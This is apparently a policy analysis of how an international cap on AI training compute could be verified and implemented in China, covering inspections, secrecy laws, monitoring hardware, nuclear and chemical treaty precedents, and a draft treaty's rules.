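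An AI agreement could repeat the mistake of reading too much into a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a country refuses, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But suppose a secretive country would refuse a particular inspection 50 percent of the time if it was complying and 90 percent of the time if it was not. If the United States was 80 percent confident that the country was complying, a refusal should lower that confidence to 69 percent. This would justify asking for another kind of evidence, but it would be far from proof of a violation.

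Negotiators can sometimes redesign an inspection to reveal less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors more limited access. At one production site, inspectors used a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without learning the design of permitted ones.

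### What inspectors might learn in a data center

Satellites can find a large data center, but the chips that answer customers' questions there can also train a forbidden model. Earlier arms control efforts met both conditions. The great powers could limit battleships in the 1920s without inspectors because spies could see one being built years before it was finished. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of governments that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

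Inspectors measuring a training run could also see a company's finished models, training methods and customer data, which may be stored in the same data center. Even counting the chips could be sensitive in China, because serial numbers on restricted Nvidia hardware might lead American investigators to the smugglers who supplied it. A company could therefore have a strong reason to keep inspectors out even if it had never approached the cap.

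China's general secrecy makes the problem worse. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls the press and hides many of its affairs, because inspectors are more likely to learn something new. They also expect inspections to be harder at sites with a role in military or internal security. A telecom carrier's data center that serves the police as well as AI companies would be harder to open to inspectors than one used only for commercial training.

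Chinese planning could help here. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment so that governments can inspect them later. Beijing could direct commercial training to particular buildings in the western hubs and keep government work out of them. But military clusters would still need some other form of monitoring, because they would otherwise be the obvious place for a state-backed violation.

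The United States also has secrets to protect. Its AI companies would worry about Chinese inspectors stealing their models, and some of their data centers serve the military. China is unlikely to agree to a verification scheme that the United States would refuse at home.

### Chinese secrecy and data laws

Chinese companies would need explicit permission to answer many of the inspectors' questions. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science, technology and the economy as well as defense. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, giving foreigners data related to national security can count as espionage even if the data isn't classified. An engineer could reasonably fear that the number of chips in a strategically important cluster counts as such data.

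Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Companies can be fined up to 5 million yuan if a breach has serious consequences. An international AI inspectorate might not count as either kind of body, but a cautious company would still seek approval before sharing data with it. The same article requires officials to handle foreign requests according to treaties that China has joined, so an AI treaty could solve the problem by specifying what data inspectors may receive.

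Chinese officials enforce the limits on sending data abroad. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory, 2026) describes a September 2025 case in which they penalized the fashion company Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval. Training data often contains personal information too, but inspectors could avoid some of these restrictions by examining the data inside China and taking only their conclusions home.

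The larger problem is that these laws restrict companies much more than the state. Cory points out that no independent court can review the state's access to data, and that officials do not have to disclose when they have accessed it. If they ordered a data center to change its logs, a foreign government could not count on learning about it from a lawsuit or a published report. Cory argues for a tougher American policy on digital trade, but this point does not assume that Beijing intends to cheat.

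The US government also has little experience with the CAC, the regulator that holds information on Chinese models. Cory found no public record of direct contact between the CAC and any US government agency. The CAC belongs to both the Party and the state, so American officials might not know whether a decision to withhold a file was routine regulation or a political order.

China's leadership could change its secrecy law quickly, so the law would be a poor excuse for refusing inspections indefinitely. An exemption would need to name the records inspectors can see and protect the employees who provide them. Without that protection, the people inspectors meet could be afraid to speak, even if Beijing publicly welcomed the inspections.

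### Declarations and visits

Baker and colleagues want AI companies and cloud providers to declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. A declaration proves little by itself, but it gives inspectors specific claims to test. The requirement also makes hiding a cluster a violation, even if inspectors never discover what the cluster did. Beijing has incomplete knowledge of private clusters, so its first declaration might be unintentionally wrong.

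Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose visiting data centers, checking the declared chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Political willingness matters more than technology, since physical access can often make up for missing technical tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

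Inspectors could do some checks by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote inspections as less reliable than visits but intrusive mainly during setup. The paper suggests testing such methods on exported chips before using them for an AI agreement. The H200s that Chinese companies keep in Hong Kong might be suitable for a trial, because American export licenses already give the US government a reason to ask where they are.

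To find out how a site used its chips, inspectors would need to examine its network connections or its computations. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers to customers but not the constant updates that a large training run requires. Inspectors could check the link speeds without reading any code, which makes this one of the more promising ways to protect secrets. It would suit sites that serve customers, but not those that are permitted to train large models.

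### Equipment that checks the computing

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three rely on technology: features inside the AI chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use or other physical signals. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle detect violations without the others, but each has to cover both declared and hidden computing. A violator will look for the weakest point, so even excellent monitoring of declared clusters is of limited use if an undeclared cluster is easy to hide.

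Features inside the chips would reveal the most. A chip could sign a record of the code and data it used to certify it. Some leading chips already have related security functions, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would resist a determined government. The US government would have little reason to trust records signed by a Huawei chip. The Chinese government is suspicious of Nvidia's chips too, and in July 2025 the CAC summoned the company over possible backdoors in the H20. Replacing flawed chips would also be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

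Separate devices avoid part of this problem because both governments could examine their design and watch their manufacture. One such device, a network tap, would record samples of the traffic between chips, and inspectors would check the samples against the work the company had declared. The inspectors would need a way to read encrypted traffic. The strongest taps would also require changes to hardware that manufacturers package closely with the chips.

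Sensors would be simpler to add, but they would provide less information. Inspectors could rerun random pieces of a declared job on computers they trusted, then use power readings to check whether the declared jobs accounted for all of the site's computing. If they could account for 95 percent of it, the remaining 5 percent at a site with 10,000 H100-class chips would allow about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, well below a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Across China's entire AI capacity in July 2026, however, the same 5 percent would allow about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for several runs of 10²⁶ FLOP if a developer could combine it.

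Researchers are still developing these tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for recording all the data entering and leaving a cluster, as raw evidence of how its owner used it. The paper also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause too. Recording the traffic of declared clusters would address only part of his concern, because the method does not attempt to find undeclared computers.

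### A data center that both governments trust

Inspectors need somewhere to examine sensitive records without taking them back to their own country. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, ideally in a country not closely aligned with China or the United States. Both governments would check its hardware and guard the building, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

A check on a Chinese training run might work like this:

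1. During the run, verified equipment in the Chinese data center produces short codes that fix the contents of the records without revealing them.
2. China later sends the encrypted records to the neutral data center.
3. Computers there confirm that the records match the codes, so China cannot substitute a false set.
4. The computers test whether the run complied with the cap, and both governments receive only the result.

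The system could fail if either government tampered with the equipment or the host country seized the building. Human inspectors could help with ambiguous cases, but they can't be made to forget what they see. Harack and colleagues discuss barring them from certain jobs for years or even keeping them in isolation, but concede that the harshest restrictions would usually be unworkable.

This proposal would reduce the conflict between openness and security more than ordinary inspections would, because the United States would never see the Chinese model. But the neutral data center could check only records that had passed through the verified equipment, and a secret cluster would produce no codes for it to check.

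### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People may know about hidden computing that inspectors cannot find. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding many of the staff who build and maintain data centers. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. If those 30 were carefully selected and each had only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, it would be about 3 percent.

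A state-backed program would try to be the third kind. Chinese law permits the death penalty in the most serious espionage cases, and officials could watch employees and their families. Regular private meetings between inspectors and staff might help, because a whistleblower would not have to contact inspectors secretly. But Beijing would have to allow the meetings. Automation could also further reduce the number of people who know about a project.

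Foreign intelligence agencies can gather evidence without China's permission, which makes them especially important for finding undeclared computing sites. They could look for unexplained power connections, intercept communications or recruit somebody inside a company. But the United States might refuse to reveal a source, and China could then dismiss the accusation as invented. A tip would be more persuasive if the agreement also let inspectors visit the suspected site at short notice.

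| Method | Chinese cooperation | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Essential | Usable now | May be false or incomplete |
| Visits and cameras | Essential | Usable now | Inspectors see chips more easily than jobs |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Essential | Minor changes to existing technology | Unsuitable for large permitted training runs |
| Network taps | Essential | Needs development and installation | May need redesigned hardware |
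| Power sensors and reruns | Essential | Technical problems remain | Small errors add up |
| Features inside chips | Essential | Existing versions may be hackable | Each side distrusts the other's chips |
| Neutral data center | Essential | Not yet built | Covers only recorded work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Needed for regular, safe contact | Usable now | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Intelligence | Unnecessary | Usable now | Hard to share or prove |

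Researchers disagree about how long the technical work would take. Harack and colleagues consider rules on data-center computing unverifiable today, but they think the two governments could verify them within a few years and that some external devices could be ready after several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and say that confidence depends on solving a long list of engineering problems. Both groups assume that governments want the system to work.

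### Nuclear and chemical inspectors in China

China already admits international inspectors to some nuclear sites. Its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect in 1989 and lets the agency choose which sites to inspect from the civilian facilities China has offered. The agency's lists from the 2010s show three facilities under safeguards: a nuclear power plant at Qinshan, the HTR-10 research reactor near Beijing and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi. Most of China's civilian reactors were not on those lists, and the agreement does not cover weapons or military sites.

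The Shaanxi plant is the most interesting precedent because enrichment technology can be used to make weapons material. China can evidently admit foreign inspectors to such a sensitive site when it chooses. But China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state, so these inspections do not check whether it is keeping to a limit on its arsenal. China has also stopped sharing information it once shared voluntarily. It used to report its stock of civilian plutonium every year, but stopped after the figure for the end of 2016.

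Chemical inspections are a closer comparison because China has given up chemical weapons altogether. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors can visit these places in China:

- former chemical weapons production facilities that China declared
- a facility that makes small amounts of the most dangerous agents for research on protection
- commercial plants that handle listed chemicals, or make other organic chemicals, above set quantities
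- sites with chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned, such as Haerbaling in Jilin province

The commercial inspections show that Chinese companies can work with foreign inspectors under a treaty, despite the country's secrecy laws. But inspections on the same schedule would be too infrequent to enforce a compute cap. Most of the lower-risk plants get five days' notice and a visit of no more than 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. At that rate, inspectors would reach each of the 42 large AI clusters about once every two years. A developer could finish a 90-day training run between visits, or use the five days' notice to pause it and move the files.

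The convention also allows a government to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site it suspects, declared or not. An AI agreement would need something similar to deal with hidden clusters. But in the convention's first 25 years, no government requested one. Accusing a powerful country strains diplomatic relations, and an inspection that finds nothing could embarrass the accuser, as the *Yinhe* search did.

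During a challenge inspection, the host may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples from the pipes, but in a data center, logging off the computers would hide the activity they came to check. An AI treaty would therefore have to guarantee access to the job records, perhaps through the neutral data center.

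## How a cap on training compute would be carried out in China

Chinese officials would have to turn a signed cap into orders that companies obey before foreign inspectors could check anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty detailed enough to examine how they might do this. The treaty would put the United States and China in charge. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. They want to stop anyone from building AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task, so their limits are much stricter than the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP in earlier examples.

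### What the draft agreement requires

| Size of the run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if it is post-training | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report the run in advance with its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |

Post-training is further training of a finished model. It includes any new training of models that predate the agreement, because developers have already released many of them and nobody can recall the files. The draft is inconsistent about the middle band, since its text requires the inspectors' approval but the commentary describes only a duty to report.

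Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section would take 36 times the compute the cap allows. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. They would also ban research that speeds up this decline.

The duties on chips apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners may keep their chips but must house them in declared facilities, where inspectors monitor their use continuously. Each government has 120 days to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network links. It must update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data center, and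 a factory they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

Such a low cap leaves officials very little time. The 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 22 hours, long before the monthly electricity meter reading.

### Decision, law and lead agency

The decision to cap training compute would have to come from Xi and the other top Party leaders, because no lower body commands both the ministries and the army. Asia Society finds that Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Ding Xuexiang, for example, oversees planning and technology but not industry or the internet regulator. An order from Xi would reach all of them, but only Xi could settle their disputes over how to carry it out.

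Ratifying a cap should be easy if the leadership wants it. On November 6, 2026, Chinese lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Beijing has promoted the organization and plans to base it in Shanghai, so joining it is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a cap.

A training permit would also need a domestic law or action by the State Council. China still had no national AI law that month, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council could probably act sooner than the legislature, which matters because the draft's 120 days begin when the agreement takes effect.

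The NDRC is the agency most likely to lead, but it is also responsible for economic growth. In July, its spokesman Jiang Yi cited an estimate that the computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment during the current Five-Year Plan, but also warned against a disorderly rush to build (信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*). MIIT knows more about chips but has a similar conflict of interest, and lawmakers removed its minister on the day of the ratification vote. CAC has a smaller stake in construction, but it controls neither electricity nor building permits. Beijing would probably need a small office above all three, with no investment target of its own.

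The draft also requires an agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and punish banned research. The agency's first list of researchers could be short, since the papers on DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, three leading Chinese models of 2024 and 2025, list 544 contributors in total. The agency would still need specialists who could tell banned research from permitted research.

### A register of chips and a permit for large runs

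China could list its biggest sites almost immediately, starting with the 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips in the official count. Scher and colleagues suggest registering clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest, although the treaty text gives only 120 days for all of them.

The smallest clusters would be the hardest to detect. MIIT's database is meant to include centers with more than 100 racks, enough for roughly 180 H100s, while the draft's duties begin at 17 H100s. Seventeen H100s draw about 24 kilowatts, too little to trigger an energy review or appear on Shanghai's list of large power requests. Sales and customs records would help, but not with smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think China may have 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s.

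The draft suggests subsidized electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. Provinces that already discount power for data centers with Chinese chips could add this condition to the discount. Owners of smuggled chips would probably also want an amnesty.

No Chinese agency issues permits for training. Energy reviewers do not ask about models, and CAC asks too late to approve a training run in advance. A permit office would need to know the planned FLOP, the chips and the code before training began. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10²² FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens, so a permit requirement at that level would cover a lot of ordinary development. If each of the 1,245 services with a national filing needed one larger run a year, inspectors would have to decide more than three applications a day.

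### Expertise without authority

For each application, inspectors would have to confirm that the code used only approved techniques. China has people who could do this, but they mostly work in institutes without regulatory power, which Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap. CAC, MIIT, the police and the state security ministry each have authority over part of the problem, but Beijing has not clearly given any agency the power to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

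Much of the technical skill is in institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded that year as an apparent counterpart to foreign governments' AI safety institutes, is a network of existing organizations. Several members test models, but the association itself does not. Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with developers as American ones do, or that they can run classified tests with the security services.

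Chinese officials are building a safety benchmark, and in September the third version of the national AI safety framework was published, covering AI agents and open-source models (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). Either could guide an evaluator, but somebody would still need the power to hold a model back.

According to Asia Society, Washington has the same gap. The government's main source of testing expertise is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but it cannot block a release. The security agencies have more authority but less experience testing models. One exception is the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024.

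CAISI's political position is also weak. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic that month showed that the US government could take a model off the market before deciding who should judge the danger.

The lack of a trusted evaluator in China would harm a cap less than it would harm release testing, because counting FLOP takes engineers and auditors rather than experts on cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the draft also lets its international technical body pause a permitted run that shows worrying capabilities, and evaluations help decide whether to change the thresholds. Without its own trusted evaluator, China would depend on foreign experts for both judgments or veto them.

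### Monitoring, penalties and reports abroad

The grid, telecom and data-center records that Chinese officials already have would not reliably identify a forbidden training run within a day. The draft therefore calls for on-site inspectors and cameras, and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Scher and colleagues compare this on-site inspection to that at American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors. Beijing would have to give its own inspectors access to job records at private clusters and train enough people to understand those records.

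Officials could punish violations by disconnecting a site, replacing managers at state-owned companies or stopping founders from leaving the country. They have no penalty designed for compute violations, and the Cybersecurity Law's fines are too small to deter a leading developer. They have recently enforced AI rules against publicly visible products. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher AI enforcement to content labeling and new rules for particular sectors, and Mills names the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI among those punished over labels. The draft requires penalties for researchers and organizations that do banned research but does not mention local officials who protect them, so Beijing would have to add its own rule for those officials.

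If Beijing found a training run above the cap, it would have to halt the run and report it to the technical body, which shares everything with Washington. The foreign ministry could deliver the report, but it cannot make the NDRC or the army supply the facts. Companies would also need clear permission under the secrecy laws to hand over code and serial numbers.

The draft is weakest when the United States doubts what China has reported. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so China could veto an inspection of its own site. If China agreed, inspectors would get access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it.

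After a veto, Washington could turn to sanctions or, as a last resort under the draft, to sabotage or military strikes on the chips. It would be very reluctant to attack a nuclear power over an ambiguous satellite image, and Beijing would know that. Changing the voting rule would strengthen the agreement more than threatening force would.

### Three violations

Suppose a private lab has a permit to train with half the compute allowed under the cap, but continues the run past that limit on a registered cluster of 10,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP on the third day. Resident inspectors with access to the job records would probably catch it, because it would have run longer than its permit allowed. Under today's rules, officials would probably miss it, at least until the lab filed a chatbot with regulators.

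Suppose a city protects a local AI company by reporting its computing cluster as an ordinary cloud business. Central officials would probably find the cluster through power, tax and sales records, but they might not learn what it was doing. In the earlier example, Beijing had an 18 percent chance of hearing through the city about an illegal training run. Adding an independent inspection with a 50 percent chance of exposing the run would raise the total chance of detection to 59 percent. The inspectors would have to come from outside the province. Even if Beijing discovered the run, the city's leaders could ask it to spare the region's best AI company, which might then go unpunished.

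A secret state project would pass every domestic check, because the officials responsible would be protecting it. Only foreign evidence could expose it, and the chance of detection depends heavily on the project's size. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful to foreign governments for detecting clusters of 10,000 H100s or more. For clusters of 1,000, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful and do not list power monitoring. They estimate that 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so foreign governments would probably miss a small violation unless an insider reported it.

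The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A project that sought a large lead through computing power would therefore need a much bigger site, which satellites would be more likely to find. Even if the US government found the site, it might be unable to prove what was happening inside, because the Chinese government could veto an inspection.

### The same levers and other commitments

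China is better prepared for release testing than for a cap, because CAC can already block a chatbot's public release. Officials would mainly have to add tests for dangerous capabilities and give a competent evaluator a say in whether a model is released.

Incident notification needs much less control over computing than a cap on training compute does. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed system for incidents that threaten national security. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that by mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Beijing could order its main developers to report incidents within hours, but an official would then need the authority to pass embarrassing news to Washington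 before every ministry had agreed on the wording.

| Existing lever | Cap on training compute | Release testing | Incident notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project approval and energy review | Partial: can block large new sites | Little use | Little use |
| Electricity supply | Partial: can stop a run once officials find it | Little use | Can help contain an incident |
| Shareholdings and instructions to companies | Partial: strongest with large, visible firms | Useful: can delay a release | Useful: can require prompt reports |
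| Chip sales and import records | Useful for large legal purchases | Little use | Little use |
| Computing network | Partial: misses many private clusters | Little use | Little use |
| Filing and registration of AI services | Weak: comes after training | Strong for public services | Partial: identifies the provider |
| Main gap | Permits before training and access to job records | An evaluator with authority | A definition of an incident and an office that can report it |
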